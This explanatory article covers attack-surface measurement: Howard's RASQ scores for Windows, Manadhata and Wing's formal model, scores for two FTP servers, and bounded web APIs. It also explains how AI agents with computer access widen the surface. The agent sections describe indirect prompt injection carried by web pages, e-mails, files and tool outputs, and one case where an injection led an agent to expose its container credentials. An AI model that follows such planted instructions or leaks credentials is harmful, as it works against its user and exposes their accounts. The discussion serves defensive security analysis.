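# Attack surface in software security, and how AI agents with computer access expand it

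## What is an attack surface, and what is an AI agent with computer access?

The attack surface of a system is the set of points where an attacker can send data into it, get data out of it or cause an effect on it. Engineers use the idea to judge how exposed software is, whether or not anyone has found a fault in it, and to decide which parts to switch off or restrict. They developed it for operating systems, mail servers and similar programs, whose inputs a developer can list in advance. An AI agent with computer access is a language model that can run commands, open files and browse the web on a person's computer. It is much less obvious which inputs a developer should list for an agent.

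Michael Howard, a security program manager at Microsoft, introduced the term "attack surface" informally for Windows in February 2003. In *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* (2003), he noted that developers can defend only against the attacks they know about, and new methods of attack keep appearing. Programmers also make mistakes. Howard reproduced an e-mail exchange in which a colleague offered a few lines of supposedly secure code that set aside memory for a piece of text. The code measured a 4-byte pointer to the text instead of the text itself, so the program would reserve far too little memory and write past the end of it. A good reviewer would catch that mistake, but no reviewer can catch every mistake or check code against a technique that nobody has invented.

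Instead of trying to predict flaws, Howard recommended that vendors ship products with the less-used features turned off. An attacker cannot attack a feature that is not running, so this protects customers even from undiscovered flaws in those features. Defaults matter a great deal because a feature that runs on every machine gives attackers many targets. Howard did not intend this to replace careful programming, and told developers to keep reviewing and testing the code they had switched off.

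Howard's 2004 follow-up article, *Attack Surface*, describes a case where the policy worked. Early that year Microsoft fixed a flaw in PCT, an old and little-used protocol for encrypted connections. The faulty code was in both Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003. Windows 2000 web servers with encryption enabled ran PCT by default, so the fix was critical for them. Windows Server 2003 came with PCT disabled, so attackers could not reach the flaw unless an administrator had turned the protocol on. But the policy can also break useful features, and Howard conceded that nobody would want the only perfectly safe system, which is one that runs no code. When Microsoft cut down Internet Explorer in Windows Server 2003, for example, Windows Update stopped working and the developers had to make changes to restore it.

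### Surface, vulnerability and vector

Howard used banks to explain the difference between "attackability" and vulnerability. Every bank is open to attack, but that doesn't mean every bank has a flaw a robber could use. Howard's group applied the same distinction when it scored successive versions of Windows. It counted and weighted the features an attacker could target, so the scores don't measure how well those features were written.

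The definition now current in the United States keeps this idea. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets security guidelines for federal agencies, defines *attack surface* to include every point on the boundary of a system, component or environment where attackers "can try to enter, cause an effect on, or extract data from" it. A point belongs to the surface if an attacker can make an attempt there, even if the attempt fails. The definition also assumes a boundary that somebody can draw, which is easy enough for a mail server. Other definitions are also in use. NIST's *Glossary* gathers terms from many publications and, apart from a few that come from law, does not present them as official or preferred. Howard's 2004 article used a broader definition that covered code, interfaces, services, protocols and even practices, with most attention to whatever a stranger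 can reach without logging in.

A bank branch illustrates the difference between an attack surface, a vulnerability and an attack vector. The branch's attack surface consists of its front door, rear door, counter windows, night-deposit slot and telephone line. If the lock on the rear door is faulty and a thin blade can open it, that fault is a vulnerability, which NIST defines as a weakness in a system, its procedures, its controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit. An attack vector is the particular route a robber takes, such as going down the alley after closing time, opening the rear door with a blade and reaching the safe. If the manager knows about the fault, replacing the lock removes the vulnerability. The manager could instead follow Howard's approach and brick up the rear door, so that the state of the lock no longer matters.

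### Entry points, exit points, channels and privilege

*An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) formally defines Howard's informal idea so that engineers can calculate it. Most later work builds on the paper's terms for the software equivalents of doors.

An entry point is a part of a system that receives data from outside, directly or through another part. In a web server, the routine that accepts a visitor's user name and password is an entry point. If it passes them to a second routine for checking, that routine is an entry point too. An exit point is a part that sends data outside, directly or through another part. A routine that writes to a log file is an exit point because people and programs other than the server can read the log. A channel is a means of communicating with the system, such as a network socket, which is the software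 end of a network connection.

An attacker can get data into a system without connecting to it, by altering a file that the system will read later. Manadhata and colleagues therefore counted untrusted data items as another kind of resource in the attack surface. An untrusted data item is stored data, such as a file or cookie, that the system reads or writes and an attacker can also reach. Agents constantly read stored material, so this part of the old definition matters more for them than it did for mail servers.

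Privilege is what a running program is allowed to do on the machine, for example as an ordinary user or as administrator. It determines how much an attacker gains from a successful attack because, in Manadhata and colleagues' model, an attacker who takes over a routine gains that routine's privilege. Howard's 2004 article gives the example of a flaw in Crystal Reports, a reporting product, that could let an attacker read and delete files on a server. Microsoft warned of the flaw in June 2004. On servers that ran Microsoft's web software, ASP.NET, under its default low-privilege account, an attacker could use the same flaw to read files but not delete them, because the account's privilege limited the damage.

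A trust boundary is a line where the level of trust changes. Data from a stranger's browser crosses one when it reaches a web server, and a program crosses one when it switches from an ordinary account to the administrator's. Much of secure programming consists of finding these boundaries and checking whatever crosses them.

### Model, harness and tools

A language model by itself takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It becomes an agent when developers put it in a loop with tools. *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) defines an LLM (large language model) agent as one that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool is an action the agent can call, such as reading a file, running a command or clicking on the screen. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the harness, the ordinary software around the model,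 executes the request and feeds the result back.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the loop with the task of putting next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The harness first collects what the model will need, including the earlier conversation, stored notes such as the user's location, and descriptions of the available tools, in this case a weather service and a spreadsheet writer. It turns these into opening instructions, adds the user's request, and sends the resulting list of messages to the model. Whenever the model replies with a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the list and sends the list back. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or after a maximum number of steps. The harness then sends the user a closing message.

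The security problem starts with the message list, which holds the harness's instructions, the user's request and the weather service's reply. Whoever controls the weather service can therefore add text that the model will read. In traditional software security terms, every tool result from outside crosses a trust boundary. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted data in the same list.

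Writers disagree about what a harness includes. Some use "scaffold" for what developers assemble before the model runs and "harness" for the software that then runs it, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that a running agent keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents, so the two do not stay separate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used both a wide and a narrow definition of "harness". Its glossary for Claude Code, its programming agent, includes file access, command execution and permission checks, while its *Scaling Managed Agents* limits the term to the loop that calls the model and passes on its tool calls. The wide definition suits security better because an attacker may find a flaw in any of the software it covers.

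### Three grades of access

Two agents with the same model can differ greatly in what their tools let them access. Access falls into three broad levels: text input and output only, a fixed list of narrow tools, and access to the operating system.

A model that only takes in text and returns text is not yet an agent by Willison's definition. An attacker can still do some harm, for example if a user pastes in a contract containing a planted sentence that skews the model's summary. But the attacker can only do this harm through the user, who reads the summary and decides whether to act on it.

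Narrow tools remove some of that protection. Suppose an airline gives its assistant three tools: one looks up a booking by its reference, one changes a seat, and one e-mails a receipt to the address on file. The assistant now acts by itself, and an attacker who misleads it can change passengers' seats. Still, the assistant can do only these three things, and a developer wrote each tool, defined the arguments it accepts, and can check every call against simple rules.

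Operating-system access is different in kind. The agent works through the shell (the program that accepts typed commands and starts other programs), files, the screen and a browser. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a user who starts Claude Code in a folder gives it access to the files in that folder, files elsewhere with permission, and any command the user could run; an extension adds the browser. Counting tools is of little use here because a shell tool accepts any command. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a harness with tools for handling files, running shell commands, searching and fetching web pages and managing subordinate agents, along with 14 more for operating a desktop. The shell tool alone lets the agent run every program on the machine and any program it can download or write. A developer who adds a tool for running arbitrary code to the airline's assistant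 gives it the same grade of access, unless something outside the tool confines the code.

An agent with access to a computer may still be restricted in how it uses that access. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness asks the user before editing a file or running a shell command. In its automatic mode, a second model reviews most actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. Other agents have looser controls. Pirch and colleagues concentrated on OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, and similar agents. These agents work across a user's files, shell, e-mail and calendar, hold the passwords or keys for these accounts, and can install "skills" written by third parties. By May 2026, OpenClaw had more than 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, 5 of them critical and 41 of high severity. In February, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal had documented hundreds of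 malicious skills. Pirch and colleagues interpret these figures as signs of a broad attack surface, which is plausible, though the figures count flaws and malicious skills rather than points of exposure. OpenClaw was also one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Howard observed in 2003 that popular products attract more attackers.

Agents are open to indirect prompt injection, an attack with no close counterpart in the Windows systems Howard studied. The attacker places instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an e-mail or a file, so that the agent follows them instead of its user. The attacker needs access only to that material, not to the agent. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) lists support tickets, images, logs, stored memories and the output of other tools among the possible carriers. Models sometimes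 follow such instructions, so each carrier is a possible entry point.

What an attacker gains depends on what the agent can access. In an early version of Anthropic's hosted agent service, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container, or isolated software environment, as the credentials for other services. An injection that got Claude to read its own environment was enough to expose those credentials, which an attacker could then use to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic responded by moving the credentials to where that code could not reach them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, reports that excessive permissions increase the harm and that agents frequently hold keys to mail, payment and cloud accounts.

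How easy an agent is to attack and how much an attacker gains from it can differ. An agent that reads all of a company's incoming mail but can only sort it into folders is easy to reach but of little value to an attacker. One that can delete databases but takes orders only from two named engineers is hard to reach but valuable. An agent with a shell, a browser and its user's files tends to be both easy to reach and valuable. The claim to be tested is that operating-system access changes both where an attacker can enter and what they gain by entering.

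## How is an attack surface formally defined and measured?

To compare how exposed two systems are, engineers have to decide what to count and how to weight it. Howard offered a simple method in 2003. His group reviewed past vulnerabilities in Windows, identified the feature each attack had come through, and ended up with 17 features. Four are ways to connect to the machine: open sockets, endpoints for remote procedure calls (routines that other computers can call), named pipes (channels between programs) and connections that need no login. Three concern services, programs Windows runs in the background. Another four belong to the web server and three to user accounts. The remaining three are files, system settings and shared folders that anyone can change.

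Each feature has a weight, from 0.1 for a minor threat to 1.0 for a severe one. A machine's Relative Attack Surface Quotient, or RASQ, is the sum of the weights of all the listed features it has open or running. Howard, Pincus and Wing published the weights in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*. An open socket adds 1.0, but a named pipe adds only 0.8 because attackers generally cannot reach named pipes over the internet. A service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and another 0.9 if it runs with an administrator's rights, so a service with both properties adds 2.1, about five times as much as one with neither.

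Howard scored seven configurations of Windows:

| Configuration | Score |
|---|---|
| Windows NT 4 | 316.9 |
| Windows NT 4 with Option Pack (includes a web server) | 597.9 |
| Windows 2000 | 348.9 |
| Windows XP | 189.5 |
| Windows XP with its firewall on | 124.4 |
| Windows Server 2003 | 173.9 |
| Windows Server 2003 with its web server | 188.8 |

Windows Server 2003 scored about half as much as Windows 2000. A little of that difference arose because Windows 2000 ran a web server by default and Windows Server 2003 did not. With its web server installed, Windows Server 2003 still scored 46% less than Windows 2000. Installing the Option Pack on NT 4 added 281 points, while installing the web server on Windows Server 2003 added only 15. Howard credited the difference to the team that had redesigned the web server.

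Howard warned that the numbers mean nothing in isolation and can't accurately compare different products. He also conceded that a developer could lower a score artificially by putting several features behind one counted point. He and his co-authors later gave Windows against Linux as an example of a bad comparison, because attackers use different features of the two systems and the threats to them differ.

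Howard and colleagues added three features to the list, for programs that run scripts or small embedded applications, and compared the new scores with users' experience. The Code Red and Nimda worms had been far more dangerous to NT 4 machines with the web server than to those without it, as the scores would suggest. Following Microsoft's security checklists cut the score of NT 4 with its web server from 598.3 to 395.4, and that of Windows 2000 from 342.2 to 305.1. Code Red did not affect machines set up this way. These results support the totals only weakly, because Howard had chosen his features by looking at past attacks, which made some agreement likely. Also, the secured NT 4 machine still scored higher than a default Windows 2000 machine, even though Code Red could infect only the latter. Howard and colleagues preferred comparing systems feature by feature to relying on the total.

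### Carriers and eval functions

The 20 features are specific to Windows. To describe other systems in the same way, Howard and colleagues sorted what attackers use into three dimensions. The first is targets and enablers. A target is a program or piece of data that the attacker wants to control, and an enabler is any other program or data that the attack relies on. The second is channels and the rules for communicating over them, called protocols. The third is access rights, meaning who may do what to each program or piece of data. More targets, more channels or broader access rights make the surface larger. Howard and colleagues did not claim that these were the only dimensions or that they were independent.

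They also named two kinds of data that viruses and worms depend on. An executable is data that some program can run or interpret. A carrier is data with an executable embedded in it, such as an e-mail message with a malicious attachment. An eval function interprets an executable and produces its effects. Browsers, mail programs, scripting engines and databases all provide eval functions, and two eval functions may interpret the same executable differently. In a typical worm attack, the attacker sends a carrier to the victim's machine, uses an enabler such as a browser to extract the executable, and gets an interpreter to run it.

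Microsoft's security bulletin MS02-005, from February 2002, provides a worked example. Windows 2000 and Windows XP used a component called MSHTML to display web pages. MSHTML was supposed to display objects embedded in a page whatever their size, but the programmers had left out a check on their length. An object longer than 512 bytes overran the memory set aside for it. Most oversized objects would have crashed the component, but a carefully constructed one could make MSHTML run any code an attacker had hidden in it, with the user's rights.

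In Howard and colleagues' terms, the web page is the carrier, the code hidden in the object is the executable, and MSHTML is the target. They described two attacks that reach this flaw through different channels. In one, the victim visits the attacker's website, and the browser passes the page to MSHTML. In the other, the attacker sends the page as an e-mail, and Outlook Express passes it to MSHTML when the victim views or previews it. Both attacks also require a setting that lets pages run embedded controls. Because the flaw was in MSHTML, Outlook Express was only an enabler of the e-mail attack, though people usually thought of it as the target.

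Howard and colleagues defined a vulnerability as a difference between what a program can do and what its designers intended:

Vul = Beh(Actual) − Beh(Intend)

Here Beh is the set of all sequences of states and actions that a program can go through. Running code from an oversized object is part of MSHTML's actual behaviour but not its intended behaviour, so it remains when the intended behaviour is subtracted from the actual. Adding the length check would remove the vulnerability, but engineers can also leave a flaw in place and block the path to it. For example, turning off macros in a word processor removes an eval function for one type of document, and blocking attachments keeps executables away from the programs that would run them. The danger of a document therefore depends on the programs that will interpret it, and anyone listing a system's exposure has to consider both the documents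 and the programs.

### Entry points, exit points and the triple ⟨M, C, I⟩

Howard's method of scoring Windows required an expert who knew its features and the history of attacks on them. Manadhata and Wing ran into this problem when they tried the method on four versions of Linux. They identified 14 classes of feature from past attacks but had no basis for weighting them, so they resorted to counting. In *A Formal Model for A System’s Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007) therefore looked for a definition based on the program itself, not on the history of attacks.

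Their model places a system *s* in an environment ⟨U, D, T⟩. U is the user, who is the attacker in this model. D is a store of data such as files, cookies and database records. T is the set of other systems that *s* can communicate with. The system consists of methods, which are the routines in its code. Each method has a precondition, which must be true before it can run, and a postcondition, which is true after it runs.

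A method is a direct entry point if it receives data from the environment in any of these ways:

- The attacker or another system calls the method and passes data to it. A web server's method for accepting page requests is an example.
- The method reads an item from the data store, as when a web server reads its configuration file.
- The method calls another system and gets a result back, as when a web server asks a separate application server for the contents of a page.

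An outsider has to call the program only in the first case. In the other two, the program fetches the data itself, and whoever controls the source can influence that data.

The model recursively defines indirect entry points, which are internal methods that get outside data from another entry point. Suppose a direct entry point m₁ receives a data item *d*, and running m₁ makes it possible to run an internal method *m* that uses *d*. Then *m* is an indirect entry point, and so is any internal method to which *m* passes *d* in the same way. For example, if a visitor's text goes through five methods this way, all five are entry points.

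Exit points are defined similarly, but for data leaving the system. A method is a direct exit point if it returns a result to a caller outside the system, writes to the data store, or passes data to another system it calls. It is an indirect exit point if it passes data to another method that sends the data out.

Channels and untrusted data items make up the rest of the surface. A caller needs a channel to reach a method, so every channel appears in the precondition of at least one direct entry or exit point. Untrusted data items count only if they persist between runs of the program. Despite their name, they include data an administrator would normally trust, such as a mail server's own configuration files. The model does not separately count short-lived data, such as a password that a visitor types in, because it already counts the entry point that receives the data.

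Manadhata and colleagues defined a system's attack surface as a triple of sets, ⟨M, C, I⟩. M contains every method that serves as an entry or exit point, C contains the channels, and I contains the untrusted data items. All three sets depend on the system's environment, so connecting a web server to another application server may change the web server's attack surface even if its code stays the same.

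### Why a larger surface allows more attacks

System A has a larger attack surface than system B if each of A's three sets contains everything in B's corresponding set and at least one contains something more. Manadhata and colleagues proved that, all else being equal, every potential attack on B is then also a potential attack on A, and A is open to at least one further attack (attacks(A) ⊃ attacks(B)).

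In the proof, a potential attack is any sequence of actions, by the system and its environment together, in which data enters or leaves the system. Suppose A is identical to B except for one additional method, *m*. Any sequence possible for B is also possible for A, because A has all of B's methods and they work the same way. If *m* is a direct entry point, something in the environment can send data to it, so A has at least one sequence that includes *m*, and B has none. If *m* is an indirect entry point, some direct entry point leads to it, and the same reasoning applies. For an additional channel, the argument is that some method needs the channel before it can run. That method can never run in B, so the case reduces to that of an additional method.

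For developers, this means that adding a routine to a program's interface increases the number of potential attacks, however well they write the routine. But "potential attack" here includes ordinary use, such as a customer logging in with the right password, since data enters the system then too. Howard and colleagues had used a narrower definition, which required an attack to involve a vulnerability. The theorem also applies only with "everything else being equal", so it does not cover a change such as a new login check, which adds an entry point but makes other methods harder to reach. Nor does it help an administrator choose between two competing products, since each will usually have some methods that the other lacks.

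### From a set to a number

To compare such products numerically, Manadhata and colleagues weighted each method, channel and data item by its damage potential-effort ratio, because a plain count of entry points would treat all of them as equally useful to an attacker. Damage potential is the harm an attacker can do by using the item, and effort is the work of acquiring the access rights needed to use it.

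They estimated a method's damage potential from the privilege with which it runs. For a channel, they used the protocol, because some protocols let an attacker send arbitrary bytes and others are more restrictive. For a data item, they used the type, because a file can contain executable code but an entry in the Windows registry, where programs keep their settings, cannot. In all three dimensions, effort depends on the access rights an attacker must have first.

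Dividing one by the other assumes that the attacker weighs benefit against effort. The formal model gives another reason to use the ratio. A method with high privilege lets an attacker go on to call many other methods, and a method that needs few access rights can follow many others. Either property lets the method appear in more sequences, and so in more potential attacks. This suggests that a higher ratio goes with more potential attacks, but it does not show that the two are proportional.

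The final step borrows from risk analysis, where the risk from a set of events is the sum of each event's probability multiplied by its consequences. Applied to methods, this gives:

risk from methods = Σ p(m) · der(m)

Here p(m) is the probability that method *m* has a flaw an attacker can exploit, and der(m) is its damage potential-effort ratio. Nobody can estimate p(m) reliably. Manadhata and colleagues therefore set it to 1 for every method, which amounts to assuming that every entry point and exit point is exploitable. They made the same assumption for channels and data items. The probabilities then disappear from the formula, and the measure of the attack surface is a triple of sums:

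⟨Σ der(m), Σ der(c), Σ der(d)⟩

The sums run over the methods in M, the channels in C and the data items in I. Assuming that every method has a flaw is pessimistic, but like Howard's policy of turning features off, it allows for flaws that nobody has found yet. It also means that careful programming cannot improve a system's score, because a routine that experts have reviewed for years counts as much as a new one with the same privilege and access rights.

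### Two file servers

Manadhata, Wing and colleagues applied the measure to ProFTPD 1.2.10 and Wu-FTPD 2.6.2 in *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Two FTP Daemons*. Both are open-source programs that let users upload and download files over the File Transfer Protocol (FTP). They are similar in size, at 28,000 and 26,000 lines of code.

To find the entry points, the researchers listed the standard functions a C program must call to receive data, such as "read". They counted any method that called one of these functions as a direct entry point, and found exit points with a similar list. To determine each method's privilege and access rights, they marked where the code changes the program's privilege or checks a user's password. They counted a method twice if it could run under two combinations of privilege and access rights. They found channels and files by watching the programs run. They had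 no tool to trace data from one method to the next, so they left out indirect entry and exit points, and their totals are underestimates.

The weights came from the researchers' knowledge of Unix security. Methods that run as "root", the Unix administrator, have a damage potential of 5. Those that run under ProFTPD's own special account, which can access every file on the server, have 4, and those that run as an ordinary logged-in user have 3. Effort is 5 if the attacker must already be root, 3 if the attacker must be logged in, and 1 for anonymous users, guests and people who have not logged in. A root method that anyone can reach thus has a ratio of 5/1, while one that only root can reach has a ratio of 5/5. The sums for methods work out as follows:

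| Server | Privilege of method | Access needed | Entry and exit points | Ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProFTPD | root | root | 16 | 5/5 | 16.0 |
| ProFTPD | root | logged in | 25 | 5/3 | 41.7 |
| ProFTPD | root | none or anonymous | 27 | 5/1 | 135.0 |
| ProFTPD | special account | logged in | 10 | 4/3 | 13.3 |
| ProFTPD | special account | none or anonymous | 29 | 4/1 | 116.0 |
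| Wu-FTPD | root | logged in | 11 | 5/3 | 18.3 |
| Wu-FTPD | root | none or anonymous | 39 | 5/1 | 195.0 |
| Wu-FTPD | ordinary user | logged in | 14 | 3/3 | 14.0 |
| Wu-FTPD | ordinary user | anonymous or guest | 55 | 3/1 | 165.0 |

These contributions add up to 322.0 for ProFTPD and 392.3 for Wu-FTPD. The published figure for ProFTPD is 312.99, apparently an error, since the 2006 calculation gives 321.9. With ProFTPD's data score corrected from 21.50, the full published results are ⟨312.99, 1.00, 18.90⟩ for ProFTPD and ⟨392.33, 1.00, 17.60⟩ for Wu-FTPD. Wu-FTPD is more exposed through its methods, mostly because more of them run as root and accept data from people who have not logged in. Each server opens one network channel, so their channel scores are equal. ProFTPD is slightly more exposed through its files.

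The weights also matter for files. Wu-FTPD has 44 file entries and ProFTPD has 42, so a plain count would make Wu-FTPD more exposed. But 23 of Wu-FTPD's entries are accessible only to root, and each of these adds just 0.2.

Manadhata and colleagues kept the three sums separate so that administrators could choose according to what worried them. Someone afraid that an attacker would gain root privilege should prefer ProFTPD, and someone mainly concerned about the stored files should prefer Wu-FTPD. They later measured two mail servers in the same way and got ⟨522.00, 2.25, 72.13⟩ for Courier and ⟨383.60, 3.25, 66.50⟩ for Cyrus. Courier's printed counts and weights give only 473.67 for methods, but this is still higher than Cyrus's total.

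### Do the weights and totals hold up?

The ratio depends on numbers that somebody has to choose, and the choice can reverse the result. Manadhata and colleagues tested this by varying the gap between successive privilege levels, and the gap between successive levels of access rights, from 1 to 20. Wu-FTPD had the larger score for methods (444.6 to 349.7) when the privilege gap was 2 and the access gap was 17, but ProFTPD had the larger score (1,785.3 to 1,672.1) when the privilege gap was 17 and the access gap was 6. A wide privilege gap makes ProFTPD's special account count for far more than the ordinary user accounts under which much of Wu-FTPD runs.

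They advised users to choose a medium gap for privilege (3 to 14 in their analysis), because access rights cannot affect the order of the two FTP servers if the gap is very small or very large. Yet their published weights of 3, 4 and 5 have a gap of 1, which is in the range where Wu-FTPD always scores as more exposed. The claim that ProFTPD has the safer methods therefore depends heavily on a judgment about how much worse it is to lose one account than another. Other results depended less on the weights. Courier had a higher score for methods than Cyrus under almost every choice of weights, because it has many more entry and exit points, and changing the weights never reversed the order of the servers on channels or data.

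To check the assumptions behind the measure, Manadhata and colleagues surveyed 20 experienced Linux administrators by e-mail. Most agreed that methods (95%), channels (95%) and data (85%) were the right things to measure. Fewer (70%) agreed that the damage potential-effort ratio indicates how likely attackers are to use a method, channel or data item. The administrators also accepted privilege as a guide to damage and access rights as a guide to effort. But only 45% agreed that a channel's protocol indicates the damage it allows, and only 45% agreed that a data item's type does, so the results were inconclusive on both points. Some of those who disagreed argued that the damage depends on the method that processes the data, and that a file and a cookie are equally attractive to an attacker. Manadhata and colleagues suggested that perhaps every channel and data item should have the same damage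 potential, which would simplify the measure.

They also analyzed 110 Microsoft security bulletins published between January 2004 and February 2006, which yielded 202 observations because some bulletins covered several flaws or gave different ratings for different versions of Windows. Consistent with the measure's assumptions, flaws in methods with higher privilege tended to be rated more severe, and flaws that required more access rights tended to be rated less severe. However, Microsoft bases its ratings on the impact of a flaw and the difficulty of exploiting it, which are by definition close to damage potential and effort. The analysis therefore supports using privilege and access rights as reasonable stand-ins for those judgments, but it cannot show that a system with a higher total suffers more attacks.

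Vulnerability reports provide a little evidence on the totals. Three public databases each listed more reports for Wu-FTPD than for ProFTPD (one to none, four to two, and seven to three), which matches the order of their scores for methods. But this compares only two programs with very few reports, and the same flaw can appear in more than one database.

The Sasser worm is better evidence for including access rights. Sasser exploited a flaw in a Windows interface that anyone could reach on Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Microsoft had restricted the interface to local administrators in Windows Server 2003 to reduce its attack surface, and the worm did not affect that version. This supports the idea that requiring attackers to have more access can protect a flawed program. It is little evidence that a score of 312.99 is meaningfully better than one of 392.33. Manadhata and colleagues acknowledged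 that they had not validated specific measurements, and they planned to do so by comparing scores with real attacks.

### Six meanings of one phrase

*Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers most often cite Manadhata and Wing's 2011 journal article, *An Attack Surface Metric*, for a definition of "attack surface". The 2018 review examined 644 papers from a mid-2016 search of five databases. Of these, 459 neither defined the phrase nor cited a definition, 86 cited a definition, 48 gave their own, and 51 were irrelevant. The papers with no definition or citation made up 71% of the total and about 77% of the relevant papers.

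Few of the papers applied the idea to actual code. Theisen and colleagues found only 41 that dealt with individual functions, source files or compiled programs. They classed 352 as theoretical, a category that also included papers whose level of detail was unclear.

Theisen and colleagues used six themes to sort the 19 definitions that other papers had cited. Methods definitions cover a system's code, channels and data, and include the one by Howard, Pincus and Wing, which Theisen and colleagues regard as the standard. Features definitions list the parts of a system open to attack, such as ports and services, so a Windows machine with 50 running services has a larger surface than one with 30. Flows definitions cover the paths that data and control can take, which may change with a user's level of authorization. Adversaries definitions cover all the ways an attacker could do damage and leave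 out entry points for which no attack is feasible. Barriers definitions, unusually, identify the surface with defenses such as firewalls instead of the points they protect. Reachable Vulnerabilities definitions count only the flaws that users can reach.

Theisen and colleagues recommended that writers pick the theme that suits their field and state their choice. The choice can affect whether a change to a system counts as reducing its attack surface. Suppose an administrator closes an unused port on a mail server, and the program behind that port has no flaws. This reduces the server's attack surface under a Features definition, but not under a Reachable Vulnerabilities definition, under which the port was never part of the attack surface.

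## Why does a web API have a bounded attack surface?

An application programming interface, or API, lets one program request data or an action from another. A web API receives these requests over a network, often from a website or a phone app. Each request combines a verb, such as GET or POST, with a path that names what to read or change. Each combination of verb and path is an endpoint.

Consider a company that runs an API for its employees' expense claims. It has three endpoints:

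| Endpoint | Action | Input |
|---|---|---|
| POST /claims | Submit a claim | Amount, date, currency, receipt |
| PUT /claims/{number} | Correct an unpaid claim | Claim number, amount, date, currency, receipt |
| GET /claims/{number} | View a claim | Claim number |

The receipt is a photograph or PDF that the employee uploads.

### One request from start to finish

An employee pays 42.50 euros for a taxi and submits a claim from a phone app. The app sends the claim's four values to POST /claims with a token, a signed piece of data that identifies the employee.

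The request first reaches an API gateway, a program that sits between callers and the service. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), a NIST guide, explains that a gateway matches each request to an endpoint, applies that endpoint's rules and passes the request to the code behind it. The gateway finds POST /claims on its list of endpoints. It would reject DELETE /claims/1042, because the company never wrote an endpoint for deleting claims.

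The gateway then authenticates the employee by checking the token's signature and expiry date, and checks that this employee may submit claims. It looks at the details of the claim only after these checks pass. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend this order because error messages about the details can leak information. If the service rejected duplicate receipts before checking who was asking, a stranger could find out which receipts were already on file. General checks, such as a limit on request size, can safely come earlier.

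Next, the gateway compares the request with a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields the endpoint accepts. The amount must be a positive number no greater than 5,000, the date must be a real date, the currency must be one of 30 three-letter codes, and the receipt must be an image or PDF under 5 megabytes. The gateway rejects any request with additional fields, so an employee can't add a field that marks the claim as approved.

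The request now reaches the handler, the code that the developers wrote for this endpoint. The handler gets an exchange rate from another company's API and converts the euros into pounds. It then adds one row to the database, using the employee number from the token rather than one supplied in the request. The database command has fixed wording with gaps for the values, and the database treats whatever goes into the gaps as data. The service returns a claim number, and the gateway also checks this response against a schema, in case it contains something the caller shouldn't see.

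### What "bounded" means

A developer with the source code can write down all three parts of this service's attack surface, ⟨M, C, I⟩:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Methods | The three handlers; the routines that check tokens and fields; the routine that reads the exchange rate; the routines that use the database, configuration file and log |
| Channels | The connection for incoming requests; the connection to the exchange-rate company |
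| Untrusted data items | Claims and receipts in the database; the configuration file; the log |

A web API's attack surface is bounded because developers can list its endpoints, each input has a declared type, and the developers wrote the possible effects in advance and run them under a limited account.

A specification usually lists the API's endpoints. Many companies write theirs in OpenAPI, a standard format that programs can read. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend that every API have a specification and that every organization keep an inventory of its APIs that records who owns each one.

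Declared types limit what a caller can send to an endpoint. The number of possible receipts is still enormous, but the service handles each one as a file to store, never as a claim number or a command. A well-chosen type can also make some bad inputs impossible, such as a negative quantity when developers store quantities as unsigned integers.

The effects are limited because each handler does only what its code provides for. POST /claims adds a claim, and no combination of amount, date and currency should make it send an e-mail or delete a file. The service also connects to the database through a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. This account can read, add and change rows in the claims table, but it can't delete them or open the payroll table. These limits matter most when the code fails. An attacker who takes over the handler through a memory flaw, like the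 one in MSHTML, can make it run new code, but the database will still block access to the payroll table.

### What engineers can do with a bounded surface

A reviewer can take the endpoints one at a time and ask who may call each one, what it accepts and what it changes. For larger systems, OWASP's *Attack Surface Analysis Cheat Sheet* suggests sorting the points of attack into groups by risk, purpose and technology, then counting the points in each group and reviewing some of them. (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a community that publishes free security guidance.) The counts also help reviewers notice when a new release has changed the risk.

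Testing tools can generate requests from the specification without access to the source code. *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks* (Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri, 2026) adds security tests to EvoMaster, an open-source tool of this kind. The tool works out who may do what from the service's replies, so testers don't have to specify it. In one test, it finds a request that the service refused because the user had no right to the record, then requests the same record without login details. If that succeeds, the service checks login details only when callers supply them.

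These additional tests are quick because the endpoints are known. Their number grows in proportion to the number of endpoints, and they take seconds or minutes to run after a main testing session that typically lasts an hour.

A specification also makes changes visible. If the next release adds DELETE /claims/{number}, anyone comparing the old and new specifications will see the new endpoint and can ask whether the company needs it, since, by Manadhata and colleagues' theorem, it adds potential attacks. Chandramouli and Butcher also recommend comparing the specification with live traffic, which can reveal endpoints that developers didn't declare.

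### Bounded does not mean small

A few endpoints can have a lot of code behind them. Sahin and colleagues tested 36 existing APIs, including *languagetool*, which had only 2 endpoints but 174,781 lines of code. Another, which Norway's public administration uses to process child benefit, had 183 endpoints and 143,556 lines. Indirect entry points also count as part of the attack surface, so it can be much larger than the number of endpoints suggests.

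A request may also reach services beyond the one that receives it. In *RESTberus*, Toniutti, Baldo and colleagues (2026) ran six API testing tools on two systems made up of many small services that call one another. On average, 11.7% of the distinct failures the tools triggered occurred in a service further along the chain of calls than the one that received the request. These were server errors and not necessarily vulnerabilities, but testing the first service alone would not have reached the code that produced them.

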